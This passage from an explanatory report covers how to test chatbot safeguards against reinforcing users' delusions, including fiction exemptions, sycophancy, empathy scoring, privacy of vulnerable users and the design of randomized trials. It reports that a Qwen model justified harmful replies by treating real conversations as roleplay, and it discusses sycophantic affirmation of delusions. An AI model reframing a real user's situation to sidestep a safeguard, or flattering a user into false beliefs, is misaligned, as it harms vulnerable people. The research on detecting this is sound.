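Exempting fiction from a safeguard leaves a gap, because a model can treat a real conversation as fiction. DelusionEval found that one Qwen model's reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as roleplay or metaphor. A good test would pair a user who is clearly writing a story with one who uses similar words about his own life, and check that the safeguard treats them differently.

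An intervention may also take away support that people valued. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions it examined. One person who claimed to work in mental health defended ChatGPT's affirming style as a legitimate technique, and another user disagreed. These forum comments don't show that the style helped anyone, but they suggest asking users, after a change, whether they still have someone to talk to.

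Empathy is harder to score reliably than safety. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, agreement between people was only 0.27 to 0.49 on the four measures of empathy, well below their agreement on safety. A judge could therefore detect that a chatbot has stopped confirming delusions but miss that it has become cold. Making it warmer again could create another problem, since Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that more empathy might reduce open harm but increase dependence.

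### Privacy and experiments with people at risk

Checking for relapse means linking a person's conversations over weeks, which creates a detailed record of someone who may be ill. Removing names isn't enough to protect that person. For DelusionEval, software replaced the identifiers it could detect, and eight researchers then searched the selected passages for those it had missed. They didn't release the longer histories, which are the most useful for studying a loop, because they couldn't reliably make them anonymous.

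An operator can reduce the risk by keeping scores instead of transcripts where possible, limiting who can read any transcripts it keeps, and setting a deletion date before collection starts. Asking for consent is harder when someone is in crisis, so it makes sense to ask users earlier, while they are well.

Simulations and studies of healthy volunteers can't show whether a safeguard helps someone who is becoming delusional. The fairest way to find out is a trial that compares the current product with a version that earlier tests suggest is safer. The trial should never make the chatbot worse for people at risk, and both groups should have the same access to crisis help. The team should decide in advance which results would stop the trial early.

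If the change works, even this design allows some harm that the change would have prevented. In the trial with 67,000 users in each group, the comparison group would have about 23 more cases than if it had also received the change. When the replay and live tests have already produced clear results, a provider could instead release the change to everyone in random order over a few weeks. Users still waiting would briefly serve as a comparison group, though the trial would be less likely to detect a slow effect on belief.
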